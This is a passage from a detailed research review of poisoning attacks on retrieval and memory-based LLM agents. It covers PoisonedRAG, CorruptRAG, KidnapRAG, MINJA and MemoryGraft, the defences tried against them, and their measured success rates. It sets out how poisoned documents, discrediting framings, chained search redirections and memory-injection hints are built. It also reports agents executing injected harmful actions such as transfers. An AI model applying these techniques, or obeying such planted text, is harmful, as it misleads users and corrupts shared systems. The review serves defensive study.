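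Another of their attacks suggests what happens when retrieval is certain. It puts poisoned demonstrations directly into the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent reads before every task, and adds a trigger to the user's query. The average success rate was 42.12%, but it varied widely between models. GPT-4o called the attacker's tool in every test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 17.50% and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 8.25%. The main obstacle to poisoning GPT-4o's memory therefore seems to be getting the poisoned plan retrieved. Ordinary memory poisoning succeeded about as often against Claude 3.5 Sonnet as this attack did, so better retrieval might not have helped the attacker much.

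Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect poisoned plans. A language model asked to spot them missed 66% and wrongly flagged 20% of the honest ones. Perplexity-based detection also did poorly, because the malicious plan was often a single short step and therefore simpler than the honest plans around it. The same is true of many poisoned demonstrations.

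## One poisoned document: single-pass retrieval compared with an agent's search loop

The AgentPoison tests did not show whether an agent's loop makes it easier or harder to mislead than a single-pass system. Researchers have since compared the two on a simpler kind of poisoning, the false fact. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds a document to the knowledge base to make the system give that answer. This needs no trigger, because the attacker writes the document to match a question people already ask.

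In the most detailed comparison so far, the attack succeeded about half as often against an agent that could search repeatedly as against a single-pass system. But that attacker had not planned for repeated searching, which later attacks exploit.

### From five poisoned texts to one

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, split the attacker's job into two conditions. The system has to retrieve the poisoned text for the target question, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. Each poisoned text P therefore has two parts, joined end to end:

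P = S ⊕ I

I is a short false passage. The attacker has a language model write it, checks that a model given only I produces the wrong answer, and tries again if it doesn't. On average this took between one and three attempts. S is meant to get the text retrieved. An attacker with a copy of the embedder can optimise S, but simply copying the target question into S worked about as well. So the attacker needs no access to the model, the embedder or the existing contents of the store.

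The attack succeeded on 97% of target questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, with a knowledge base of 2.68 million Wikipedia texts and Google's PaLM 2 as the model. The success rate was 3% when the poisoned text contained only the question and 69% when it contained only the false passage.

Zou and colleagues added five poisoned texts for each question, and the system retrieved five. About 96% of the retrieved texts were poisoned, so the model had almost no other text that could contradict the false answer. When the system retrieved 50 texts instead, about a tenth of them were poisoned, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA's multi-step questions fell from 99% to 41%.

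*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limited the attacker to one poisoned text per question, which left room for four unpoisoned ones. With GPT-4o-mini, PoisonedRAG then succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions. The paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded 95% to 97% of the time under the same limit.

CorruptRAG does this by making a claim about the other documents. Suppose the question is when a certain bridge opened, and the genuine passages give 1932. A plain contradiction would only give 1936, while a CorruptRAG text adds that 1932 is an old error that newer evidence has corrected. The genuine passages then seem to fit the attacker's story, in which many sources still repeat the error. The attacker must know the right answer to discredit it, but for most factual questions that is easy to find.

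These texts contain no instructions, so defences against prompt injection did very little. A model asked to spot attacks caught 95% of texts containing an explicit instruction but only 10% of CorruptRAG texts. A defence that supplied more correct material cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded at least 80% of the time. This difference matters for agents because a search loop is supposed to be good at finding more correct material.

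### Korn's comparison

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested both kinds of text on several systems built around the same model, GPT-5-mini. Zou and colleagues had already run a short test of knowledge-base poisoning on a ReAct agent, although Korn believed nobody had tried it on a searching agent before. The attack by Zou and colleagues succeeded against the agent on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions from three datasets, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% for single-pass retrieval. They didn't report how often the agent retrieved the poisoned texts, so part of the drop may be due to the agent wording its own searches, which would match a copied question less closely.

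Korn used 921 questions from Natural Questions and a knowledge base of 2.68 million passages, with one poisoned document per question. The attacker knew the question and its correct answer but not what kind of system would read the document. Korn kept only questions for which an ordinary search found a correct source in the top ten passages, and dropped those where the attacker's supposedly wrong answer was arguably right.

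The single-pass system put ten passages into one prompt. The agent had a search tool that returned ten passages at a time and another that opened a document by its identifier, and it decided for itself when to stop. A third system, a recursive language model, received far more text, typically about 2,600 passages from all the articles that a broad search had touched. It wrote code to search and filter this material and called itself on selected pieces. (A fourth, in which ten agents debated one passage each, failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions with no attack at all, so its results are hard to interpret.)

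In one condition, the poisoned document was a plain contradiction, 80 to 120 words in the style of a reference work. In the other, it was a CorruptRAG text rewritten as fluent prose, with the question at the front. Both documents contained the same wrong answer. The success rates below cover only questions that each system answered correctly without an attack, and all figures are percentages.

| | Single-pass | Agent loop | Recursive model |
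|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no attack | 92.0 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Plain contradiction: retrieval success (approximate) | 61.5 | 61.5 | 94.5 |
| Plain contradiction: end-to-end success, given retrieval | 49.3 | 14.9 | 16.1 |
| Discrediting text: end-to-end success | 81.9 | 43.8 | 24.4 |

All three systems retrieved the discrediting text almost every time.

The search loop cut the success rate of plain contradictions by about 70% and that of discrediting texts by about 47%. Discrediting the honest sources, rather than just contradicting them, almost tripled the attacker's success rate against the agent but raised it by two thirds against the single-pass system. The loop looks like good protection against ordinary errors, such as an outdated policy page, but it still failed on more than four questions in ten against a deliberate attacker.

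Korn also asked how much of the discrediting text's advantage came from its wording and how much from better retrieval. Let Q∩ be the questions for which a system retrieved both kinds of poisoned document. Then

content effect = success of discrediting text on Q∩ − success of plain contradiction on Q∩

retrieval effect = overall difference in success − content effect

For the single-pass system, content accounted for 32.2 points of the overall 50.2-percentage-point difference, and retrieval for the other 18.0. For the agent, content accounted for 30.2 of the 34.5 points. Content's share was larger for the agent partly because plain contradictions seldom fooled it even when it retrieved them, so retrieving more of them would have added little. Still, an operator who only improves the ranking of search results will leave most of the problem in place.

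### Wrong answers and hedged answers

Korn counts an attack as successful if the response conveys the attacker's answer and doesn't produce the correct one. Judging by the totals, this includes many responses that hedge by presenting both answers without choosing one. Discrediting texts succeeded against the agent on 423 of the 921 questions, but the agent gave only 270 wrong answers. At least 153 of the successes, more than a third, must therefore have been other kinds of response, and hedging is the only category large enough to account for them.

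Korn's counts also make it possible to work out what each system did with a discrediting text, this time across all 921 questions:

| Response (%) | Single-pass | Agent loop | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.5 | 51.5 | 69.1 |
| Both answers, no choice | 10.9 | 18.2 | 1.5 |
| Wrong answer | 72.5 | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| No definite answer | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If we count only wrong answers, the loop did better than the headline rates suggest, and the recursive model had no advantage over it. The recursive model improved on the loop by giving correct answers in place of hedged ones.

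The importance of a hedged answer depends on how it is used. A person who reads that sources disagree about a date can check it, but the shop's agent has to either issue the refund or not, and this experiment can't show which it would do.

### Why the loop might help

Korn's explanation is that an agent can reword its query and look for corroboration, which works like an informal majority vote among sources. That is plausible, but Korn did not analyse which documents the agent consulted. The single-pass system also had honest passages, usually nine, so in many cases it could have compared sources in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that CorruptRAG worked about as well when a single-pass system retrieved 30 texts as when it retrieved five, so having more passages is probably not enough. It may matter more that the agent can check a particular claim, or that it reasons more before answering.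 Giving the single-pass system everything the agent had read would help separate these explanations.

The recursive model's result is also hard to interpret. Its input contained one poisoned passage among thousands rather than one among ten, so its resistance may owe as much to dilution as to how it processes text. It was also slow, taking a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 11.0 for the agent and 6.4 for the single-pass system.

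One of Korn's results seems to suggest the opposite. Korn searched the wrong answers for three phrases typical of the discrediting text. At least one appeared in 63% of the agent's wrong answers, compared with 34% of the single-pass system's. Korn concludes that the loop amplifies the attacker's framing, perhaps because the agent comes across it more often.

Two less worrying explanations are possible. The agent resisted many attacks that fooled the single-pass system, so its remaining failures may be largely those where the framing was most convincing. It also tended to narrate its searches, which gave it more room to repeat a phrase. Overall, the agent gave fewer wrong answers containing the attacker's language, on about 18% of all 921 questions compared with about 25% for the single-pass system. But when the agent went wrong, it had often accepted the attacker's account of which sources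 to trust.

Korn's results come from short factual questions and a single backbone model, GPT-5-mini. The model had probably learned many of the answers in training, which would help it reject false ones, but it could not have learned a particular shop's returns policy. Every question also had at least one correct source near the top of the search results. If a company has only one page on a subject and an attacker changes it, the agent will have no other page to check it against, however many times it searches.

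The attacker also used the same documents against every system and did not adapt them to an agent that reads, reasons and searches again.

### Redirecting the next search

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did adapt their poisoned documents to the search loop in *KidnapRAG*. Corroboration protects an agent only while it keeps looking for an answer to the original question, so their attack changes what the agent looks for.

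The first document, the bait, matches a search the agent is likely to make. It tells the agent that the question rests on a mistake and recommends a search for an unusual, invented name. Nobody else has written about that name, so the attacker's next document has no competition. Later documents recommend more searches, and the last one tells the agent what to answer. In one example, a ReAct agent had to determine whether two plants were both orchids. After reading the bait, it searched for a famous quotation by a person who doesn't exist. Five searches into the detour, it gave the attacker's answer.

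To write the bait, the attacker asks the system the target question and notes the searches it makes, which some commercial products display. The attacker needs no access to the model, the embedder or the system prompt. But one document is not enough. Choi and colleagues generated five poisoned documents for every search they observed and allowed the same number for the attacks they compared with theirs.

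The following end-to-end success rates (in percent) are for a ReAct agent using Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of multi-step questions. In the merged version, one document contains the text of the whole chain.

| Attack | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| KidnapRAG, merged | 12 | 41 | 22 |
| KidnapRAG | 39 | 66 | 54 |

With the larger Llama-3.3-70B, KidnapRAG's rates were higher still, at 64%, 78% and 62%.

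The comparison with PoisonedRAG is less fair than it looks, because the target here was the same harmful response for every question, whereas Zou and colleagues designed PoisonedRAG to make a plausible false answer believable. In their own ReAct test, it succeeded 58% of the time on HotpotQA. The merged version is a better comparison because it gives the agent the same content and removes only the sequence. On HotpotQA, spreading that content over several searches more than tripled the attack's success rate.

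Without the last document, the agent never gave the attacker's answer, but its accuracy on HotpotQA still fell from 68% with no attack to 24%. An attacker who only wants the agent to fail can therefore skip that document and just misdirect the agent's searches.

A single-pass system could not run the recommended search, because only systems with a loop can be attacked through a chain of searches. The bait alone might still do some damage in a single-pass system, but Choi and colleagues didn't test one.

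The attacker does have to meet difficult requirements. Choi and colleagues assume that the search system indexes the attacker's documents, and on the open web these would have to compete with established sites, at least for the first search. On WebThinker, another agent framework, hiding the agent's intermediate steps reduced the attack's success on HotpotQA from 51% to 38% with one model. A defence called spotlighting, which marks retrieved text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, cut success from 64% to 22% against the Llama agent but only from 39% to 28% against the Qwen agent. KidnapRAG relies on instructions as well as false information, so these rates are not directly comparable with Korn's.

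### Changing how the agent reasons

An attacker may not care which answer the agent gives. In *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer*, Zhou and Wang (2025) tried to make agents waste effort or become careless by changing the tone of one of five retrieved documents. They had a language model rewrite the document while keeping its names and dates. A hesitant version suggests that the evidence is patchy and needs more checking, and an over-certain version presents the matter as settled.

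After reading a hesitant document, a ReAct agent using GPT-4.1 answered 83% of HotpotQA questions correctly instead of 84%, but used about twice as many tokens (4,300 instead of 2,100). A Reflexion agent, which also criticises its own work, used nearly three times as many tokens. By contrast, after reading an over-certain document, a ReAct agent using Qwen3-32B used slightly fewer tokens on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, but its accuracy fell from 72% to 55%.

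Zhou and Wang explain this as the agent imitating the tone of its sources in its thoughts. Single-pass retrieval should be much less exposed to the hesitant version, since it runs one search however doubtful the document sounds. An agent decides when it has checked enough, so an attacker can influence that decision.

Zhou and Wang describe the rewritten documents as factually accurate, but that seems too generous. In their example, the hesitant text keeps a film director's date of birth but adds that the original records are incomplete, a factual claim that is not in the source. This resembles a milder form of CorruptRAG, since both attacks make false claims about the state of the evidence. The change is still easy to miss, because a checker who compares dates will find nothing wrong, and a classifier trained to detect injected instructions flagged none of the rewritten documents.

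The numbers look preliminary. According to the appendix, further details will follow "once the experiments are finalized", and the abstract mentions an increase of up to 4.4 times in reasoning steps that doesn't appear in the results. A plotted measure of the agent's confidence also drops below zero, although its formula cannot produce a negative number.

The proposed defence is interesting anyway, because it monitors the agent rather than the documents. Part of it measures how closely each new search q_t resembles the average of the earlier ones:

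V_t = ½ (1 + cos(E(q_t), mean of E(q₁), …, E(q_{t−1})))

A value that stays near 1 means the agent keeps asking the same thing. Combining this value with measures of confidence and focus caught 95% of attacks, with false alarms on 6.2% of normal runs. A simple limit on the number of steps gave false alarms on 42.0% of normal runs, because hard questions also take many steps.

### From a thought to an action

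These experiments measure answers and effort, but a misled agent in the shop would pay out money. The agent writes a thought between reading a document and paying, and this could act as a check if the agent used it to reconsider its plans.

In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) hid instructions in tool results, using 510 test cases in which the attacker wants a single harmful action, such as a money transfer. A language model simulated the tools. Averaged over four models, the agents carried out the harmful action in 41.9% of cases. When a harmless request, such as a simple sum, came before the harmful one, the average rose to 81.8%. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 9.3% to 65.5%. This resembles the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to something small are more likely to agree to something bigger.

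To find the step at which agents committed to acting, the researchers wrote the agent's first thought themselves. When that thought stated an intention to carry out the harmful request, the agents did so in 87.8% of cases, or 97.1% with the harmless request included. Attackers can't normally write an agent's thoughts, so this was a diagnostic test rather than an attack. It suggests that most of the resistance comes before the thought is complete. In some runs, the agent expressed doubts in its thought but still carried out the request. This fits Verma and colleagues' earlier evidence against relying on the thought step as a safeguard.

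The rates exclude runs with malformed output, which were more common without the harmless request (about 28%, against 10% with it). Counting those runs as failures would widen the gap. A more serious limitation is that all the agents used the ReAct format, so we can't tell whether the format itself causes the problem. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to manipulate this way.

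The same effect may help explain KidnapRAG. The first search the bait recommends is harmless in itself, and an agent that has followed one recommendation may be more likely to follow the next. Choi and colleagues didn't test this directly.

Asking the agent to reflect on its own safety made almost no difference to the foot-in-the-door attack. Having a separate model review each thought worked much better. It cut the attack's success rate to between 2.0% and 12.7%, depending on the agent's model, but it also flagged 16% of harmless thoughts.

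This kind of reviewer looks for actions that seem unsafe or inappropriate, but a false fact can make a bad action look proper. Once the shop's policy page has been changed to allow refunds for 90 days, a careful agent should issue a refund on day 60, and the reviewer would have no reason to object.

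## MINJA: poisoning a shared memory through ordinary queries

In MINJA (Memory INJection Attack), an ordinary user sends queries that lead the agent to write the poisoned records itself, whereas the attackers in the earlier cases put their own text into a knowledge base. When another user later asks for something similar, the agent retrieves the poisoned records and follows them.

### What the attacker can do

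Dong and colleagues assume the attacker has a normal account, which can send queries and read the replies but can't edit the memory or touch anyone else's messages. Unlike AgentPoison, MINJA doesn't need direct write access to the memory or an odd trigger phrase in the victim's query. It is triggered by a word the victim would type anyway, such as "toothbrush" or a patient's ID. The attacker also doesn't need a copy of the embedder, because the poisoned records contain ordinary queries much like the victim's. The attack worked about equally well with six different embedders on a health-records agent.

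But MINJA depends more on how the agent's memory works. All users must share one memory, and the agent must save the attacker's runs. Dong and colleagues assume that the agent uses feedback from users to decide what to save, so an attacker could approve their own malicious run. The attacker must also guess which term the victim's query will contain and poison the memory before the victim sends it.

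Dong and colleagues say that shared memory is common because agents do better with records from many users. They cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as a way for users to share saved memories, but this example is weak because the setting lets OpenAI train its models on people's content, which is different from retrieving one person's memories for another. A hospital where all the staff use one records agent is a more convincing example.

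### How the agent comes to write the record

Let v be the victim's term and t the attacker's target, for instance two patient IDs. The attacker wants a query about v to produce the reasoning that belongs to the same query about t. An agent wouldn't normally make that jump, so the attacker supplies a bridging step, a claim that makes the switch seem reasonable, such as that one patient's data has moved to the other's file. If a_v is a query about v, b is the bridging step and R_t is the reasoning about t, the ideal poisoned record is

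(a_v, [b, R_t])

The query half looks completely ordinary, and all the poison is in the saved reasoning.

The attacker controls only the query, so the agent has to produce the other half. To make it do so, the attacker adds a hint to the query, made up of several statements r₁, …, r_n. The agent repeats the hint's claim as its own first thought and carries on from there. The attacker then sends the query again with the last statement removed, and keeps going until no hint is left:

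[a_v, r₁, …, r_n] → [a_v, r₁, …, r_{n−1}] → … → [a_v]

Each new query is almost the same as the last, so the agent retrieves the earlier saved runs as demonstrations and copies their reasoning, even though the hint is shorter each time. By the end, the agent makes the switch without any hint.

One of MINJA's targets was RAP, a ReAct-style agent that saves logs of successful tasks and retrieves similar ones as examples. In *RAP*, Kagaya, Thong and colleagues (2024) tested the agent on WebShop, a simulated online shop with over a million real products. Using GPT-3.5, RAP completed 48.0% of the shopping tasks, compared with 35.0% for plain ReAct.

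In one MINJA run, the attacker asks RAP for a child's blue toothbrush and adds a hint claiming that toothbrushes are always out of stock and that the agent should look for a certain brand of floss picks. The agent repeats the hint in its first thought, searches for the floss picks, compares two packs and buys the cheaper one. After the shortening, the memory contains a plain request for a toothbrush followed by what looks like a successful purchase. When another customer wants a toothbrush, the agent may retrieve this record and conclude, without checking, that toothbrushes are out of stock.

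A search loop helped against false documents, probably because the agent could look for other sources, but it helps less here. A search for toothbrushes would show that the shop has plenty, but the demonstration leaves that search out, and everything the agent reads afterwards is about floss. RAP also retrieves records again during a task, based on what the agent is currently looking for, so an agent looking for floss picks could retrieve the poisoned records again. Dong and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

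### Results on three kinds of agent

Dong and colleagues tested nine pairs of victim and target terms in each setting. For each pair on RAP and the health-records agent, the attacker's 15 different queries were shuffled among 50 from ordinary users. The researchers then tried 30 new queries containing the victim term. The health-records tests swapped patients in one hospital dataset (MIMIC-III) and drugs in another (eICU). A third agent answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the attack made it shift its answer by four letters. The table gives averages in percent.

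| Agent and dataset | Model | Write success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP, WebShop | GPT-4 | 96.3 | 77.4 |
| RAP, WebShop | GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Health records, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 95.6 | 57.0 |
| Health records, eICU | GPT-4 | 98.5 | 90.0 |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4 | 100.0 | 68.9 |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4o | 100.0 | 68.9 |

Both measures count responses in which the agent gives the target reasoning. The first column covers the attacker's own queries, and the second covers the victim's. The second already reflects any failures to write to memory. It doesn't measure whether the agent bought the wrong product or returned the wrong patient's data, so it isn't quite end-to-end success. In the AgentPoison tests, the agent's final action sometimes didn't match its written reasoning.

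On RAP, GPT-4o was more vulnerable to the attack than the older GPT-4. Attack success ranged from 56.7% to 96.7% with GPT-4, depending on the products, but never fell below 93.3% with GPT-4o. This may be because GPT-4o follows examples more closely, but the two models did equally badly on the multiple-choice questions, so the difference may not be general.

An operator who only watched overall performance would probably miss the attack. On queries without the victim's term, average performance fell by less than two percentage points for RAP and the health-records agent, but by ten points for the question-answering agent.

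The third agent is close to single-pass retrieval. It fetches five earlier questions with their worked reasoning, then answers once without tools. MINJA succeeded against it more often than against the health-records agent on MIMIC-III, so the attack can work without a search loop. It does require a memory of past reasoning that other people can add to. A plain chatbot has no such memory, so the hint would affect only the attacker's own conversation.

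The success rates are also a poor guide to harm: the 57.0% on patient IDs is arguably more worrying than the 98.9% on shopping. A shopper who asked for a toothbrush will probably notice the floss picks, but a doctor who asks for a patient's first recorded weight and gets another patient's has little reason to suspect anything.

In a test with three pairs of drugs, leaving out the shortening lowered write success from 93.3% to 75.6%, but attack success only from 87.8% to 82.2%.

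### Why agents copy what they retrieve

MINJA relies on experience-following, the copying that Xiong and colleagues measured. The attacker uses it first to shorten the hint and again when the victim asks a question. Xiong and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o-mini but saw the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

To measure how much damage the bad records did, they also let a driving agent retrieve the same examples as before but replaced the saved outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and when the agent was saving all its runs, the gap between the two versions grew over time as it added new mistakes to its memory. MINJA could spread in the same way. The health-records agent saves every run, so a victim's misdirected query becomes another poisoned record. On RAP, a shopper who rejects the floss picks would at least stop the agent from saving that run.

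*MemoryGraft* exploits the same tendency with records of tasks that never happened. The attacker hides the records in a document, such as a project's README, along with code that writes them to memory when the agent runs it. In a test on a data-analysis agent with GPT-4o, the document added 100 harmless records and 10 that presented unsafe shortcuts as validated and safe, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed.

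The 10 poisoned records made up 9% of the store, but over 12 ordinary requests they accounted for 23 of the 48 records retrieved. The agent searched by shared words and by embedding, then combined the top three results from each search, so a poisoned record had to rank well in only one of them.

The experiment measured only retrieval, although the paper says that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts. The attack also requires an agent that runs code it finds in documents, and an attacker who can get code to run probably has quicker ways to do damage. Still, the retrieval result suggests that a few records can have a large influence if their wording matches common requests.

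*MemoryGraft* proposes that the agent sign each record with a secret key after completing and validating a task, and ignore any record without a valid signature. This should stop records that planted code writes directly to the store. It wouldn't stop MINJA unless the validation step detected the switch, because in MINJA the agent writes the record itself and would sign it.

### How realistic the test memory was

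RAP's memory was empty at the start, and the health-records agent's held four records. The attacker then added a great many. On RAP, each of the 15 attack queries went through five rounds of shortening, which makes six versions. If the agent saved all of them, the poisoned share was

(15 × 6) / (15 × 6 + 50) = 90 / 140 ≈ 64%

The MIMIC-III test used five versions of each query, so up to 75 of the 129 records (58%) were poisoned. In the AgentPoison test on a ReAct agent, the poisoned share was 0.04%.

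Dong and colleagues did vary the number of ordinary queries, using three pairs in each setting. Attack success changed as follows (in percent):

| Ordinary queries | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, MIMIC-III (GPT-4) | 68.9 | 61.1 | 44.4 | 31.1 |
| Health records, eICU (GPT-4) | 95.6 | 87.8 | 82.2 | 88.9 |
| RAP, WebShop (GPT-4o) | 98.9 | 97.8 | 96.7 | 97.8 |

Write success on MIMIC-III also fell, from 100% to 82.2%, although Dong and colleagues report that it stayed above 90% throughout. They suggest that MIMIC-III was different because its questions are short and follow the same pattern for every patient. A legitimate record about another patient can therefore resemble the victim's query more closely than a poisoned record does.

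RAP's steady results partly reflect how the experiment was set up. Even with 100 ordinary queries, up to 47% of its memory was poisoned. More importantly, none of the ordinary queries mentioned the victim's term. RAP retrieves the three most similar records, and only the attacker had asked for a toothbrush, so adding more records about shoes or lamps would hardly change what it retrieved. In a real shop, many other customers would have bought toothbrushes, and their records could be retrieved instead of the attacker's.

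Other attackers can also reduce an attack's success. When a MINJA attack on a different pair had already poisoned the memory, the success rate fell from 50.0% to 30.0% in a test on MIMIC-III and from 86.7% to 70.0% in one on eICU.

RAP's original rule for saving runs would also have made the attack harder. Kagaya and colleagues saved a WebShop run only if it earned the full reward of 1, and a floss purchase shouldn't earn that when the request was for a toothbrush. Dong and colleagues instead let the user judge each run. A real shop has no such score, but it could check that the purchase belongs to the category the customer asked for. The attacker would then be limited to smaller switches, such as from one brand of toothbrush to another.

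### The January 2026 retest

In January 2026, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tested the missing condition, a memory that already holds honest records about the victim. It used a health-records agent, one pair of patients and one test question, about the length of a patient's last stay in intensive care. The researchers wrote 50 hints and repeated the attack with each.

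In the baseline, the memory started empty, the attacker sent two queries with hints, and the agent retrieved up to three records. The researchers then started with six legitimate records, two of them about the victim. Later tests also used four attack queries and let the agent retrieve more records.

| Honest records at the start | Attack queries | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini (%) | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
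|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62 | 52.94 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 6.67 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 13.33 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38 | 27.27 |

Six honest records almost stopped the attack. Doubling the number of attack queries made no significant difference while the agent still retrieved only three records, but retrieving more of them helped the attacker. In the last row, the agent retrieved all ten records in its memory, six honest and four poisoned, and the attack still failed more often than it succeeded. Honest records therefore seem to protect the agent in two ways, by taking up places in the search results and by giving the model a better example to copy.

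The retest also reports an "injection success" rate, but seems to use the term in two senses. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 100% to 26.67% once the honest records were present, which the paper attributes to the agent retrieving poisoned records less often. With Llama, it stayed at 99.95%, which the paper describes as the agent accepting poison into memory. The first figure seems to measure how often poisoned records are retrieved and the second how often they are written to memory, so neither is directly comparable with the figures from Dong and colleagues.

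The retest also used a weaker attack than the original. In the example given, the shortening removes only the hint's last sentence, and the attacker never sends the query without a hint. The agent compared texts by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so a leftover hint of 100 characters adds roughly 100 to the distance. This put poisoned records at a disadvantage in retrieval that full shortening would have removed.

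The sample sizes are unclear as well. With 50 hints, each rate should be a multiple of 2%, but 6.67% and 52.94% are not, so the number of completed tests probably varied.

The paper predicts that the millions of records in a real hospital system would make the attack much harder. That is plausible for patients whom staff ask about often, but even a large memory may contain no honest queries about a patient who arrived yesterday.

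### Detecting the attack

Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether each query was malicious. They tried a targeted prompt for detecting claims that one patient's data was under another's name, and a general prompt for detecting any potential risk.

| Agent and dataset | Targeted prompt: attacks caught | General prompt: attacks caught | General prompt: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
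| Health records, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| RAP, WebShop | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question answering, MMLU | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The MINJA paper concludes that a precise prompt won't work on other agents and that a general one may raise too many false alarms. This seems too pessimistic. A prompt about patient data could not have caught a hint about toothbrushes, and the paper didn't test one written for a shop. On RAP, the general prompt caught 39% of the attack queries with no false alarms, which is about six of the 15 queries an attacker needs for each pair. An operator who investigated the accounts behind flagged queries would have a good chance of finding the attacker, and could then delete everything that account had added. The attacker could respond by spreading the queries over several accounts.

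Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, offer some support for detection. They reran MINJA on MMLU with newer models. With no defence, write success was 91.79% for DeepSeek-V4, 77.04% for GPT-4o-mini, 27.04% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.09% for Qwen3-8B. When a separate language model checked the memories, write success fell below 3% for all four. A monitor that read each user's requests as a sequence kept it below 1.5%. MINJA may be easy for such a monitor to detect because the attacker has to send nearly the same query several times.

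The paper's own defence, MIND, compares the model's internal representation of the original request with its representation after reading a memory. MIND reduced the write success rate to 0.34% on DeepSeek-V4 but only to 10.38% on GPT-4o-mini, where the simpler checks did better.

The attack did less damage in this rerun than its success at writing to memory suggests. With no defence, DeepSeek-V4 answered 29.05% of questions wrongly under attack, compared with 7.61% to 10.00% under the three defences that blocked the most writes. The attack therefore seems to have added about 20 percentage points of errors, well below the 68.9% attack success rate that Dong and colleagues found on the same kind of question. The studies used different models and measures, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

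The January 2026 retest gave less encouraging results. It describes two defences. One screens queries for suspicious phrases and generated code for dangerous operations, but the paper gives no separate results for it. The other gives each new record a trust score from 0 to 1, saves only records with high scores, and reduces the trust placed in them as they age.

In a test of the trust scores against 101 attack queries, the system using GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 records it considered, including benign ones. This kept poisoned records out but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system saved 82 of 151 records and gave them all perfect scores, although 54 were poisoned, so filtering by score at retrieval couldn't separate them from the benign ones. The same model served as both agent and judge, so if a hint misled it while answering, the hint may have misled it again while scoring.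 Part of the score also came from comparing answers with the dataset's correct ones, which a working hospital wouldn't have.

An operator could instead judge records by what happens after the agent uses them. Xiong and colleagues deleted a record once the agent had retrieved it more than n times and the average quality of the results, Φ, was no higher than a threshold β:

(1 / m) Σᵢ Φᵢ ≤ β, with m > n

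Here m is the number of times the agent has retrieved the record. With a strict check against the right answers, the rule raised the health-records agent's accuracy from 38.89% to 42.65%. But a poisoned record would have to mislead several people before the rule removed it. The rule also needs a reliable judge. When a language model was the judge, accuracy on a network-security task fell from 60.67% to 53.08%.

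Newer attacks avoid some of the patterns that make MINJA detectable. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one interaction, so it leaves no series of similar queries to notice. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack that uses several experiences that each look harmless and do damage only in combination, which should make it much harder to catch by checking one record at a time.

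### Separate memories for each user

The most direct defence is to give each user a separate memory. The attacker's records would then affect only the attacker.

Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could steal the victim's account, which is still far easier than getting the system-level access that earlier attacks assumed. They are right, but this doesn't help an operator choose between shared and separate memory. One ordinary account can affect every user of a shared memory, whereas separate memories require the attacker to steal an account for each victim. A thief can often use a stolen account to place orders or read private records without poisoning anything. Poisoning would still benefit the thief, because the poisoned records would remain after the owner changed the password. Recovering a stolen account should therefore include checking its memory.

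Separate memories give each user's agent fewer examples to learn from. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, the health-records agent scored 16.89% with a fixed memory of 100 records, less than half its score when it could keep adding runs that passed the strict check. An operator could keep most records private and share only those that pass a similar check. A hospital could also remove patient IDs and share general lessons about searching its database, which would leave an attacker little chance to link one patient to another.

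But separate memories offer no protection when the victim's own agent reads the attacker's text and saves it, as happens with the README file in *MemoryGraft*.

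## MemoryDojo: one poisoned tool result followed through five memory systems

If an agent saves what it reads, an attacker may only need to put text where the agent will come across it, such as in a web page, an email or a shared document. The attacker doesn't need an account or any access to the agent's memory, because the agent can carry the text into later tasks by itself. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that follows one poisoned tool result through five memory systems and up to 59 later tasks.

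### What the attacker controls

The attacker adds text to the end of a single tool result. They can't change the user's requests, the system prompt, the memory software or anything the agent reads afterwards. Unlike MINJA's attacker, they don't need a memory that several users share. But they can't try again if the attempt fails, and they don't know what the user will ask for next.

A real attacker would also have to get the agent to open the page. The benchmark always adds the attacker's text to a result that the agent reads, so its success rates don't account for agents that would never see the text.

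*Bad Memory* (2026) compares this kind of attack to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run their code in visitors' browsers. In the reflected form, the site returns the code in its response to a single request. In the stored form, the site saves the code and sends it to everyone who loads the page. In this comparison, an instruction hidden in a tool result normally resembles the reflected form because it affects only the current task, but it becomes more like the stored form if the agent writes it to memory.

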